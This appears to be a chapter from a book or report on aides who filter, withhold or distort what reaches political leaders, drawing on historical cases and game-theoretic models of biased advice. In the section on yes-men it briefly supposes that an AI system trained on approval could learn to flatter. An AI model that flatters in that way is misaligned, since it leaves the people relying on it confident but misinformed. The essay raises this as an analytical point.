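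The committee couldn't decide how much Howard had known, because the government refused to let ministers' advisers testify about whether they had passed the doubts on to him. On 8 November Howard cited an intelligence report in support of the story. The agency that wrote the report had apparently taken the claim from ministers' statements to the press, and its head had warned one of Howard's advisers about this the evening before.

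Mike Scrafton, a former adviser to Reith, said in 2004 that he had also told Howard by phone that evening that nobody he dealt with in the defence department still believed the story. Howard said they had talked about an inconclusive video. If Scrafton is right, Howard knew about the doubts, and the deniability was only a story for the public. The title of political scientist Patrick Weller's book on the affair, *Don't Tell the Prime Minister* (2002), describes one reading of it. Government senators disagreed with the majority's conclusions. Whichever version is true, Australians voted without a correction that officials could have given them a month earlier.

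### Confidentiality

Peter Mandelson was a former British cabinet minister and a friend of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In December 2024 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced him as ambassador to Washington. The security checks started three days later. On 28 January 2025 UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the government's vetting agency, recommended denying him developed vetting clearance, which gives access to highly secret material. Foreign Office officials had the power to grant it anyway, and did so the next day.

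Starmer (2026) told Parliament in *PM statement on the appointment of Peter Mandelson* that these officials hadn't told him, any other minister or the cabinet secretary (Britain's most senior civil servant) about the recommendation. He said he would have stopped the appointment if he had known. He learned of it on 14 April 2026, about 15 months later, after Parliament demanded the papers on the appointment. The Guardian published the story on 16 April, and Olly Robbins, the Foreign Office's top official, lost his job that day, according to the New Statesman (2026).

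Robbins agreed that he hadn't told ministers about the recommendation. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of his questioning by MPs, also contains conflicting accounts of what the recommendation was. Robbins had been in the job for nine days when his director of security, Ian Collard, briefed him orally. Robbins remembered hearing that Mandelson was a borderline case, that UKSV was "leaning against" clearance and that the Foreign Office could manage the risks. He never saw a UKSV document. But one of the MPs, John Whittingdale, said the committee understood that UKSV had ticked a red box marked "Clearance Denied or Withdrawn" on its form.

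If Robbins remembers correctly, he didn't have the exact fact that Starmer accused him of withholding, because the firm recommendation on the form had become a leaning by the time of the meeting. In the missile store example, each person who handled the report made it sound more certain, whereas this recommendation apparently came to sound less certain.

Robbins defended his silence on principle. He said candidates tell vetting officers about their private lives only because they trust the government to keep the answers secret. They would lose that trust, he said, if a distant superior could learn that their case had been "a bit of a tricky one". He also argued that telling the prime minister would have meant offloading his own responsibility. Starmer accepted that the personal details had to stay secret, but said no law prevented officials from passing on the recommendation without those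 details.

Starmer has the better argument here. He had chosen Mandelson and could still withdraw him, and he needed to hear only one sentence to know that he should think again. Robbins was right that one sentence tends to lead to more questions, and a prime minister might dismiss someone over a private matter that posed no danger. But an official can give the prime minister that one sentence and still refuse to answer the questions that follow.

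Starmer's claim that he would have cancelled the appointment is harder to accept. Robbins testified that the Cabinet Office had at first thought Mandelson didn't need vetting, and that No. 10's private office kept asking when the clearance would arrive, never whether it would. Simon Case, the cabinet secretary in November 2024, had advised getting clearance before any announcement. By late January the king and the American government had approved Mandelson. Robbins conceded that refusing clearance at that point would have given Starmer "a very, very difficult problem", but insisted that this hadn't influenced the decision.

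Under the Civil Service Code, British officials must not "deceive or knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or others". This covers more than lying, since an official can mislead a minister with a true statement that he knows will leave a false impression. The rule doesn't clearly require an official to volunteer everything he knows, and the code also forbids disclosing official information without authority. Robbins told the committee that he could recite the code and had abided by it.

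His silence in January 2025 is easier to reconcile with this rule than what happened that September, after Starmer had sacked Mandelson over new revelations about Epstein. The committee asked whether anyone had raised concerns during the vetting. The foreign secretary and Robbins replied in a signed statement that the process had "concluded with DV clearance being granted". That was true, but it left out the recommendation. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the committee, compared the statement to saying that you had run to work without mentioning that a bear was chasing you. The foreign secretary didn't know about the recommendation. Neither did the cabinet secretary, who was reviewing the appointment at the same time and found that officials had followed appropriate processes.

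Robbins also recalled an instruction from No. 10 that month to make clear that ministers played no part in vetting decisions and were told only the outcome. A rule that protects a candidate's privacy can therefore also protect ministers from blame, whether or not anyone intends it to.

The Foreign Affairs Committee published its report, *The appointment of Peter Mandelson as British Ambassador to the United States*, in July 2026. The committee's summary calls the record-keeping appalling and says there was no audit trail of the decision-making and no evidence of what the measures to manage the risks had been. It concludes that officials failed the Civil Service Code. The committee also blamed No. 10, and the Standard's *Mandelson appointment as US envoy disastrous for UK committee* reports that it thought Starmer's office had foisted the appointment on the Foreign Office. Robbins had testified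 that a written record of the decision and the safeguards exists, so the missing evidence may be in a document that the committee never saw.

The official record is still incomplete. In August 2026 an MP asked which of five possible results Mandelson's vetting had produced. In its answer of 8 September, published as UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), the government refused to say and added that it was holding back some documents at the request of the police.

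Withholding the information harmed several people. Robbins went to court in July, and Civil Service World's *Olly Robbins launches legal challenge over Mandelson vetting sacking* (2026) reports that he thought an apology from Starmer would have made this unnecessary. The government settled in October for a reported six-figure sum, according to LBC's *Ex-top civil servant Olly Robbins wins 'six-figure' settlement*. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the total cost, the reply in UK Parliament's *Olly Robbins* (2026) confirmed the settlement but gave no figure. The vetting staff's union, Prospect (2026), complained that Starmer had appeared to blame them for a failure that wasn't theirs. The scandal also contributed significantly to Starmer's resignation, according to LBC's *Fresh Mandelson files show Foreign Office defended vetting* (2026), although much of the damage came from his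 choice of Mandelson.

### Illness and decline

Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke on 2 October 1919, with 17 months of his presidency left. His wife, Edith, decided what reached him. She wrote in *My Memoir* (1939) that she studied every paper sent to him, condensed those that had to go to him, and never made a decision about public affairs herself. She said she decided only "what was important and what was not" and when to present matters to her husband, but those two decisions are most of a staff secretary's job.

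She wrote that one of the doctors, Francis Dercum, had suggested the arrangement and advised against resignation. Dercum had died in 1931 and couldn't confirm this. Wilson's secretary, Joseph Tumulty, and his physician, Cary Grayson, knew how ill Wilson was and refused to help when Secretary of State Robert Lansing suggested declaring him disabled. Vice President Thomas Marshall had no official account of Wilson's condition.

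In December two senators visited Wilson to check on his condition. He received them in bed, with his paralysed left arm under the covers, and made a joke, and they left convinced that his mind was sound. The public learned of the stroke in February 1920, when one of his doctors, Hugh Young, spoke to a newspaper. Wilson dismissed Lansing the same month for calling cabinet meetings without him.

The most serious possible consequence was the defeat of the Treaty of Versailles, which would have taken the United States into the League of Nations. The Senate rejected it in November 1919 and again in March 1920, when it fell seven votes short. Wilson refused to accept the changes that might have saved it. Edith Wilson wrote that she had begged him to accept them, so he had heard at least one argument for compromise. In *Breaking the Heart of the World* (2001), the historian John Milton Cooper put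 much of the blame on the stroke, which he thought had damaged Wilson's judgement. Phyllis Lee Levin, in *Edith and Woodrow* (2001), gave Edith a much larger role, arguing that she was in effect running the presidency. On either view, the people around Wilson concealed that he was no longer fit to be president.

People arguing about Joe Biden often conflate the accusation that his aides hid his decline from the public with the accusation that they kept information and decisions from him.

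Republicans on the House Oversight Committee made both accusations in an October 2025 report, *The Biden Autopen Presidency*, after questioning more than a dozen former aides and Biden's doctor. The doctor and two aides invoked their right not to incriminate themselves. The report said aides had covered up Biden's decline and used the autopen without proper records of his consent, and it called for treating actions without such records as void. Robert Garcia, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the witnesses had described a president who made his own decisions and authorised every use of the autopen. Biden's spokesperson denied any conspiracy or cover-up. The Associated Press noted that the report contained no concrete evidence that aides had enacted policies without Biden's knowledge.

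Independent reporting better supports a narrower charge. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that a small group of advisers had limited access to Biden, that some cabinet members rarely saw him, and that his campaign's pollsters hadn't briefed him directly. Jake Tapper and Alex Thompson described a similar inner circle in *Original Sin* (2025), after interviewing some 200 people, most of them Democrats. Most of these sources talked after losing an election, when they had good reason to blame someone else. But the accounts agree, and keeping pollsters from a candidate who is deciding whether to stay in the race is a serious restriction.

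On the autopen, Biden told The New York Times in July 2025 that he had made every clemency decision. The paper also reported that for some large groups of prisoners he had approved the criteria rather than each name, and that staff had then made small changes to the lists. This process was looser than it should have been, but it falls far short of aides governing without him.

Biden's decline became impossible to hide on 27 June 2024, when he lost track of his answers in a televised debate. He left the race on 21 July, which gave his replacement, Kamala Harris, 107 days to campaign. He might still have stayed in even if he had seen the worst polls earlier, since he doubted the polls people did show him.

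### The Twenty-fifth Amendment

The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1967, provides a procedure for presidential incapacity, the problem that Edith Wilson handled in private. Under its third section, a president can declare in writing that he is unable to do the job, and the vice president acts in his place until the president declares in writing that he has recovered. George W. Bush used it for two medical procedures, and Biden used it once.

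Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment covers a president who can't or won't step aside. If the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments write to the leaders of both houses of Congress that the president is unable to discharge his powers and duties, the vice president takes over at once. (Congress may name another body to take the department heads' place, but it never has.) The president can take his powers back by writing that he isn't disabled, unless the vice president and the majority repeat their claim within four days. If they do, Congress normally has 21 days to decide, and it must assemble within 48 hours if it isn't already sitting. The president resumes his powers unless two-thirds of both houses vote against him.

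Nobody has ever used the fourth section of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, but it has safeguards that an aide's private decision to withhold information lacks. Someone the voters elected takes over, the president receives notice and can contest the claim, and there is a deadline for a decision. The section also transfers the whole job openly, whereas an aide who hides papers leaves the president apparently in charge but only partly informed.

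The procedure has two large gaps. First, a vice president and cabinet can act only on what they know, and the staff who control access to a sick president also control access to the evidence that he is sick. Marshall couldn't easily have challenged an illness that nobody would describe to him. Second, the amendment is about inability, so it gives little help to aides who think a healthy president is about to do something foolish. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, the House of Representatives asked Mike Pence to use the amendment against Trump. He refused, saying it wasn't a means of punishment.

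### Whether it is ever right

The best example in defence of withholding information is the handling of Winston Churchill's stroke in June 1953. His principal private secretary, John Colville, wrote in his diaries, published as *The Fringes of Power* (1985), that Churchill told him to keep the stroke secret and make sure the government carried on as if he were in control. Colville and Churchill's son-in-law, Christopher Soames, dealt with papers on his behalf for some weeks. They told a few senior ministers, and newspaper owners agreed to keep quiet. Churchill recovered enough to resume control and stayed in office until 1955.

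Colville could say that the withholding was brief, that Churchill could reverse it when he was well, and that Churchill approved of it. This is a respectable defence, and most people accept it in ordinary life. A friend who hides a drunk man's car keys for an evening has probably done him a favour, and the man is likely to agree the next morning. But the public had not agreed to the withholding, and Churchill could not agree on their behalf.

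Most of the other cases fail at least one condition. The airman rescue was brief, but Trump has not publicly endorsed being kept out of the room. Reagan explicitly rejected what Poindexter did, and by then the money was gone. Australians couldn't take back their votes when the truth came out in 2002. Edith Wilson's arrangement lasted for the rest of her husband's presidency. Haldeman's story of holding back Nixon's angry orders meets all three conditions, but Haldeman is the only source for Nixon's gratitude.

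Later approval is also a weak safeguard, because the leader can't approve of something he never learns about. Cohn didn't later tell Trump what he had done, and Poindexter told Reagan nothing until Meese's inquiry had found the memo. An aide who expects the leader to approve should be willing to set a date for telling him.

The best objection is that nobody elected the aide and nobody can appeal the decision. The lack of appeal is the much stronger point. If Trump disliked an argument by his defence secretary, he could answer it, ask someone else or overrule him, but he could do none of these about a letter he didn't know was missing. The South Korean government, American exporters and Congress couldn't object to the removal either. Being unelected doesn't disqualify the aide by itself, since nobody elected the people who chose Obama's ten letters either, and leaders can't govern without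 delegating such choices.

Even when aides are sincere, the risk of a mistake grows with the number who can remove a paper. Suppose ten people can each do so, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless paper to be a danger to the country. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them removes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that when any member of a group can act alone, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the need to. If a second person had to agree independently, the chance of any particular pair making the mistake would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A single AI screener serving all ten offices would not make ten independent judgements, but a mistake could remove the paper from every office.

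So the defence can justify delaying a document much more easily than making it disappear. If the prime minister in the dam example has a high fever on Wednesday night, the private secretary can reasonably keep the engineer's letter until morning, provided he tells the deputy prime minister, writes down what he did and makes sure nobody signs the contract first. Similarly, Cohn could have sent the Korea letter back with the defence secretary's objections on top.

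A defender of Cohn could say that openness sometimes fails. Proskurov refused to soften his intelligence for Stalin, and Stalin replaced him with Golikov. An aide who argues and loses his job may leave the leader with someone worse, whereas one who quietly removes a letter is still there the next day. This risk is real, and in a dictatorship it may well be decisive. But in December 2020 Trump's White House lawyers told him to his face that they opposed appointing Powell, and the next month Justice Department officials told him they would resign if he promoted Clark. He backed down on both appointments, knowing what he was giving up.

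## Gatekeepers with their own agenda or another master

Poindexter and Robbins both gave reasons for their silence that a leader, or at least the country, might have accepted. Other gatekeepers have no such defence. Some work for an outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service, some use the job to benefit themselves or a few friends, and some tell the leader what he likes to hear so that they stay in favour. These failures need different precautions, because a measure that keeps out a spy may not stop a flatterer and may even help him win promotion.

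### The East German agent in Brandt's office

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, sent Günter Guillaume and his wife, Christel, to West Germany in 1956 to infiltrate the Social Democratic Party. He sold coffee and tobacco in Frankfurt, took photographs for the party's publications and later ran its local office. In 1970 he joined the chancellery in Bonn to deal with trade unions. After the 1972 election he became one of three personal assistants to the chancellor, Willy Brandt, as the historian Michels recounts in *Günter Guillaume*.

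Security checks in December 1969 turned up two old tips that nearly kept him out. A 1954 card in the files of the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, recorded that an East Berlin publisher had sent Guillaume west to make contacts in publishing and printing and bring them under eastern influence. In 1955 a group of anti-communist lawyers had named a photographer called Günter Guillaume, who worked for the same publisher, as a suspected agent. The BND's president considered the agency's source reliable. He advised the chancellery to put the claim to Guillaume, examine his life since 1954 and consider giving him a job elsewhere. Egon Bahr, a senior official in the chancellery, wrote that some risk would remain even if Guillaume made a good impression.

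Horst Ehmke, the minister in charge of the chancellery, questioned Guillaume on 7 January 1970. A government commission later reconstructed what happened in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht, den die Kommission „Vorbeugender Geheimschutz" über die Prüfung von Sicherheitsfragen*. Guillaume seemed confident and calm. Herbert Ehrenberg, the department head who had proposed hiring him, recalled that he and Ehmke agreed the accusation was unfounded. Georg Leber, a minister whose constituency campaign Guillaume had run, sent a favourable reference.

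Meanwhile an official had compared Guillaume's security form with the papers from his arrival in 1956 and wrongly noted that they matched. Guillaume had given three different years for joining the publisher (1949, 1950 and 1951) and had omitted from the form a typing bureau he once ran. These discrepancies didn't prove that he was a spy, since honest people also get dates wrong, but they were a good reason to keep looking. The chancellery instead relied on his manner and on people who had worked with him, and he had had 13 years to win them over.

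Guillaume saw less in the chancellery than his fame suggests. Münkel, who studied the Stasi's files on Brandt, found that neither of Guillaume's jobs normally gave him access to sensitive documents. Travel was the exception, and in the summer of 1973 he handled top secret papers while on holiday with Brandt in Norway. He filmed the papers, but the films never reached East Berlin because the courier feared discovery and sank them in the Rhine.

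This seems to conflict with a 1987 press report, *Birthday greetings helped unmask master spy*, which says the court that tried him found that he had betrayed a 1973 letter from Nixon to Brandt. Guillaume later claimed to have passed on a briefcase full of such material, according to Persuasion's *Cold War Spies and Authoritarian Lies*. But he could have handed the letter to a courier, which legally counts as betrayal, without the Stasi ever reading it.

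Münkel counts 44 reports from Guillaume between July 1969 and April 1974, fewer than one a month. Only 12 concerned government policy, and the rest were about the party and the unions. The Stasi's ratings survive for 19 of the reports. On a scale where one was best, five got a two and 14 got a three. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, valued Guillaume more as a "seismograph" who sat quietly through Brandt's conversations with small groups.

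There is no good evidence that Guillaume steered Brandt. He organised Brandt's travel and carried papers in Norway, so he had chances to delay or lose them, but Münkel reports no case of it. The official inquiries are incomplete on this point because the parliamentary committee decided not to examine his access to secrets, to avoid influencing his trial (Hirsch and Gerster, 1975, *Bericht und Antrag des 2. Untersuchungsausschusses*). Still, a spy who had changed a chancellor's mind would probably have told the Stasi. When the Stasi wanted to change the result of the no-confidence vote against Brandt in April 1972, it reportedly paid a member of parliament 50,000 marks.

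An agent sent to collect information has good reason not to steer a leader by withholding papers, since every missing paper increases the risk of discovery. Guillaume therefore had an incentive to be an excellent assistant. Brandt, however, found him bureaucratic and servile, and wanted to move him in 1973. By then West German counter-intelligence suspected Guillaume of spying. It told Brandt but left Guillaume in his post, in effect using Brandt as bait.

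Police arrested Guillaume on 24 April 1974, and Brandt resigned on 6 May. Münkel also attributes the resignation to quarrels in Brandt's party, his health and fears about what would come out about his private life. East Germany had not wanted him to resign, because it was relying on him to improve relations. Wolf wrote in his diary that his service had schemed against Brandt for years and had now brought him down by accident.

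### Park Geun-hye's three aides and her friend

Park Geun-hye, who became president of South Korea in 2013, preferred written reports to meetings. One of her senior secretaries told parliament that she had not once met Park alone in 11 months. Access depended largely on three aides, Jeong Ho-seong, Lee Jae-man and Ahn Bong-geun, who had worked for Park since she entered parliament in 1998. South Korean newspapers called them the "doorknob trio" because nobody could open Park's door without them.

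Park also had an adviser with no official job, her old friend Choi Soon-sil. When the Constitutional Court removed Park on 10 March 2017, it found that Jeong had delivered most of the papers that officials sent to the president. It also found that papers on appointments, cabinet meetings and foreign trips had gone to Choi over more than three years. Choi gave opinions on them, altered some, and adjusted Park's schedule. She also suggested people for public posts, and some of them later helped her make money.

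All eight judges agreed that Park had abused her office for Choi's benefit, according to the Bangkok Post's *A look at Constitutional Court ruling on Park*. Prosecutors accused the two women of pressing companies to donate to foundations they controlled. Choi was a dangerous gatekeeper because she had a say in what Park read and a financial interest in what Park did.

The trio's role is less clear than their nickname suggests. A court convicted Jeong of passing official secrets to Choi, but he said he had sent her papers because Park wanted Choi's opinion. Courts also convicted all three over secret payments to Park from the intelligence service. These convictions show that the aides acted improperly for Park and her friend, but not that they ran the country through Park without her knowledge.

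The evidence for the best-documented harm to Park's own information comes from prosecutors rather than judges. On 16 April 2014 the ferry *Sewol* sank and 304 people died. In 2018 prosecutors said that officials had emailed Jeong 11 reports on the disaster that day, and that he had printed them for Park in two batches, one in the afternoon and one in the evening. They also said that Choi, a friend of Park's with no government job, came to the residence that afternoon and met Park and the three aides to discuss what Park should do. The ferry had capsized before most of the reports were written, so quicker delivery would probably not have saved anyone. But by the prosecutors' account, Park received these reports only twice that day, in an emergency, while Choi discussed the response with her in person.

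Park had authorised much of this arrangement, so she was only partly its victim. The Constitutional Court criticised her for hiding Choi's role and denying it whenever questions arose, which kept parliament and the press from checking it. She could have consulted a friend openly. Ministers would then have known whose comments they were getting, and somebody might have asked about the foundations.

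Park also had a warning in late 2014, when a newspaper published a leaked document from her own office alleging that Choi's former husband was meeting the three aides and meddling in government. Park dismissed it as gossip, and prosecutors focused on the leak. The person meddling seems to have been Choi herself, not her former husband. The three aides kept their jobs until October 2016.

### What Putin's services told him

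On 30 March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House released an intelligence finding claiming that Vladimir Putin's advisers were misinforming him about how badly his army was doing and how much sanctions were hurting the economy. An official quoted in WTOP's *Putin ‘misled’ about war; could lead to disastrous ending* (2022) said this was because "his senior advisors are too afraid to tell him the truth".

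The American government did not publish the evidence for its claim that Putin's generals were lying to him, and it had a motive for releasing the claim. Axios' *Putin's massive Ukraine blind spot* (2022) notes that Western governments had repeatedly declassified intelligence to undermine Putin's strategy. The claim could set Putin against his generals whether or not it was true. According to The Moscow Times (2022), Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded that the Americans "don't understand President Putin" or how he makes decisions.

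The Western accounts also suggested that Putin was finding out he had been misled. Madhani and Merchant (2022), in *Putin’s ‘yes men’ advisers are lying to him about the invasion*, reported that he had become aware of the problem and that there was now tension between him and senior officials. Jeremy Fleming, the head of Britain's GCHQ spy agency, agreed that the advisers were afraid but said the extent of the misjudgements "must be crystal clear to the regime", according to The Moscow Times' *Putin misled by advisors who are afraid, says US* (2022).

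What Putin heard before the war matters more, because it may have helped him decide to start it. The Russian investigative outlet IStories blamed the Fifth Service of the FSB, Russia's main security agency, which collected information on Ukraine. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IStories* (2022) summarises the outlet's finding that the service was generally incompetent and known for "selling air". In the English version, published by Rainforest Journalism Fund, an unnamed source calls Putin "the most uninformed person" who could have made the decision. The source may be well informed or may dislike the Fifth Service.

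But the FSB's officers may have believed their own reports. In the last days before the invasion, they told informants in Kyiv to leave the city but leave their house keys behind, according to AlterNet's *How Vladimir Putin's spies in Ukraine blew it for him in Ukraine* (2022), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. Presumably the officers expected to use the houses. The Post also reported that the FSB kept sending the Kremlin optimistic assessments even though it had polls suggesting that many Ukrainians would resist. The officers may have been lying, or they may have repeated the same claims so often that they stopped checking them.

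Not everyone told Putin what he wanted to hear. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the foreign intelligence service, wanted to delay the attack, partly because of the winter weather, and Putin refused, according to an opinion article in Kyiv Post that cites the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute. On 21 February 2022, state television showed Putin snapping at a stammering Naryshkin to speak plainly, which could have discouraged others in the room from raising doubts. Dissent didn't always end a career at once, though. Dmitry Kozak, a deputy chief of staff who had reportedly argued against the war, kept his title until September 2025.

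The Conversation's *Ukraine war inside the complex web of Russia's warring intelligence agencies* reported that the head of the Fifth Service, Sergey Beseda, and his deputy were put under house arrest on 9 March 2022. Russia never confirmed this. In March 2025 Beseda represented Russia in talks with the United States in Riyadh. A disgraced official would not usually get that assignment, which complicates the story that a furious Putin punished the people who misled him.

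There is better evidence that bad reports have continued. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary group, publicly accused the defence ministry of deceiving the president, though he was about to lead a mutiny against its leaders. In November 2025 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told Putin on camera that Russian troops had taken the Ukrainian city of Kupiansk. Three weeks later Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, filmed himself at the entrance to the city. Gerasimov's report was at best premature, but Putin may have known that and wanted the announcement anyway.

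Russia's intelligence services probably told Putin much of what he wanted to hear about Ukraine. It is much less certain that better reports would have stopped him from invading. He had published an essay in 2021 arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, so the FSB was confirming an opinion he already held, much as Golikov had done for Stalin.

### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

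A leader who knows that an adviser is biased may still miss most of what the adviser knows. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information such an adviser passes on.

Suppose a prime minister has to decide what to spend on repairing dams. The right amount is somewhere between nothing and £1 billion, with every figure equally likely. The water minister knows the right amount and the prime minister doesn't. The prime minister wants to spend the right amount, while the minister always wants £100 million more. For both of them, missing their preferred figure by twice as much is four times as bad. The prime minister knows about this bias, but can't check the figure the minister reports or punish him for a false one.

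With the amounts scaled from 0 to 1, the minister's bias, *b*, is 0.1. If the prime minister believed exact figures, the minister would add 0.1 to each. The prime minister would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the minister would add 0.2, and so on. As a result, the prime minister can't trust any exact figure the minister gives, even a true one.

A vaguer message can be believed. Suppose the minister says only "low" or "high", meaning below or above some boundary *x*. When the prime minister hears "low", he knows the truth is between 0 and *x*, so his best choice is the midpoint, *x*/2. When he hears "high", his best choice is (1 + *x*)/2. The minister will choose whichever message brings the budget closer to what he wants.

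If the truth is exactly *x*, the minister must not care which message he sends. Otherwise he would also want to send the wrong message when the truth was slightly to one side of *x*. The budget he wants, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two budgets on offer:

*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = ¼ + *x*/2

Subtracting *x*/2 and *b* from both sides gives *x*/2 = ¼ − *b*, so:

*x* = ½ − 2*b*

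With *b* = 0.1, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.3. The prime minister spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the truth is 0.28, the minister wants 0.38, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the minister honestly says "low". If the truth is 0.32, the minister wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.65, so the minister honestly says "high".

With *b* = 0.25, the boundary falls to 0. The minister then says "high" whatever the truth is, so the prime minister learns nothing and does just as well by ignoring him and spending £500 million.

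The minister can't credibly use three messages when *b* = 0.1, because the halfway rule makes each range 4*b*, or 0.4, longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest range had almost no length, the next two would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which together exceed the whole scale. More detail is possible only when the bias is smaller. With *b* = 0.01, the minister can credibly use seven messages.

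"Low" also narrows the truth more than "high" does, to a range of 0.3 rather than 0.7, because a minister who wants more money has little reason to say "low" unless it is true. An adviser is more informative when he speaks against his own interest.

A suspicious leader can make larger errors than one who is fooled. With the two messages, the prime minister's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he hears nothing. If he naively believed every figure, he would overspend by at most 0.1, and his squared error would be no more than 0.01. He would do about as well by letting the minister decide. This supports delegating to an adviser whose bias is known and small, but not trusting someone like Guillaume, whose bias nobody in the chancellery knew about.

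The mathematics is sound, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) had to repair part of a proof nearly 40 years later. The assumptions are more questionable. Real ministers have reputations to lose, and a prime minister can often ask for the engineers' costings or consult a second adviser with the opposite bias. The model applies best to secret intelligence and private conversations, where the leader has only the adviser's word to go on.

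### How bosses create yes-men

The water minister and his boss wanted different things, but a subordinate can distort his advice even if he has no view on the policy. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how this distortion can start with a sensible attempt to make people work hard.

Suppose a boss asks an analyst to investigate something and wants to know whether the analyst made an effort. The boss doesn't know the truth, but he has his own opinion, which is right more often than not. An analyst who did the work will therefore tend to agree with the boss more often than one who guessed, so the boss rewards agreement. But an analyst who can find out what the boss thinks can agree without doing the work, or do the work and then change his answer to match the boss's opinion.

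Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a city will resist an invasion. Suppose the boss's hunch is right 70% of the time, a hard-working analyst is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

An honest analyst therefore pleases his boss 66% of the time, compared with 50% for one who tosses a coin, so rewarding agreement seems to work. But an analyst who has heard the boss's opinion and repeats it pleases him every time.

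The boss then makes the right decision only 70% of the time, the same as without an analyst, but he is much more confident. If he believes the agreement is honest, he should put his chance of being right at 0.63/0.66, or about 95%. Putin's services may have had this effect on him, since reports that repeat a leader's opinion look like confirmation of it.

Nobody in this example is frightened or wicked. The analyst wants a good appraisal and the boss wants him to earn it. Fear makes it worse, as it apparently did for the American analysts who became wary of contradicting the White House. (An AI system trained on people's approval could learn to flatter in a similar way.)

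It is often hard to solve this by judging analysts on results, because results may take years and much of an analyst's work has no measurable result. Prendergast (1999) notes that firms often use a superior's judgement because they can't specify every part of a complex job in a contract. Prendergast's own remedy is to weaken the rewards, so that the analyst gains less by agreeing but also has less reason to work. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, similarly expect firms to make pay depend less on performance and to use bureaucratic rules for promotion, which lends some support to civil service pay scales.

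A leader can also keep his opinion to himself until he receives the report. This requires no resources, but it is difficult for politicians because they have usually spent decades explaining their opinions in public.

### What loyalty tests miss

All three failures can look like good service to the leader. Brandt saw Guillaume as a dull, hard-working assistant who was always available. Brandt also found him irritating, but that was little reason to suspect him of spying. Park saw three aides she had known for years and papers that a trusted friend had already improved. Putin, if the reports are right, saw experts who agreed with him.

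Leaders often try to guard against this danger by testing loyalty. They appoint old friends, ask for references, question people about their allegiance or watch who disagrees in meetings. These tests can expose a clumsy spy or an aide who has been taking money, but they didn't expose Guillaume, who stayed calm under questioning and had a minister's recommendation. The tips and the conflicting dates were more useful than anyone's impression of him because his charm couldn't change them.

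The trio would have passed almost any test of loyalty to Park. By the time she lost power, they had worked for her for about 18 years, and Jeong had sent papers to Choi because Park wanted him to. His loyalty was part of the problem, since it left no gatekeeper who would refuse. It would have been better to ask who else saw the president's papers and what that person stood to gain.

Flatterers do best on a test of loyalty. Naryshkin's doubts would have counted against him, and the people who promised Putin a quick victory would have done well. A leader who promotes the people who pass rewards agreement, which is how the boss in Prendergast's model ends up with a yes-man.

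An aide may share nearly all the leader's aims and still mislead him. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who wants the best project, as his principal does, but places less value on the option of doing nothing. Suppose an aide knows that an unfamiliar design for a dam is slightly better than a conventional one. He fears that the prime minister will cancel the scheme if he recommends the unfamiliar design, so he recommends the conventional one, although both of them would be better off with the unfamiliar one. A background check would find nothing wrong with this aide, and he could truthfully say that he was on the prime minister's side.

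## Keeping other routes open and detecting a failed filter

An engineer who preferred the unfamiliar dam would probably catch the aide who recommended the conventional one, if she were invited to the meeting. Most remedies for a failed filter are ways to get someone like her heard. They require the leader to give up time, secrecy or control over his officials, so leaders often do without them.

### Multiple advocacy

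Under Haldeman's single gate, staff were supposed to send every paper to its critics, but they also decided who the critics were. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that officials who disagree should argue in front of the president instead of settling the matter among themselves. The president, or someone acting for him, would have to find an advocate for each serious option, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they affect the decision.

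George thought this would work only under three conditions. No advocate must have far more power, expertise, information, analytical help or skill at persuasion than the others. The president must be involved enough to keep the debate fair. And there must be enough time for a proper argument.

In the dam example, the contractor's allies might have forty economists while the geologist has only a laptop. To make the argument fair, staff would have to lend her some economists as well as seat both sides at the same table. The Friday deadline would also be a problem unless somebody could move it.

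George gave the daily work to a "custodian", a job he thought the national security adviser could do. Like an honest broker, the custodian passes on the objections he receives, but he also looks for an objector when nobody has come forward. To stay trusted, the custodian shouldn't push a policy of his own.

The political scientist I. M. Destler (1972), in *Comment*, doubted that a neutral custodian would have enough influence. Presidents tend to keep aides close because they value the aides' opinions, so an aide who never offers one may stop getting invited to the meetings he is supposed to manage. Kissinger, who was not a neutral custodian, had influence partly because Nixon wanted his views.

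George (1972), in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, pointed to crises in which he thought multiple advocacy had been useful. This is only a partial answer to Destler, because a president who already wants a debate has little need for a custodian. Destler's doubt is about presidents who don't want a debate, and it is hard to see what any aide could do about them.

Debate has other drawbacks too. Each extra participant can leak, and an official who loses an argument in front of the president has a reason to take it to the press. Officials can also bargain beforehand and arrive with a compromise that none of them believes in.

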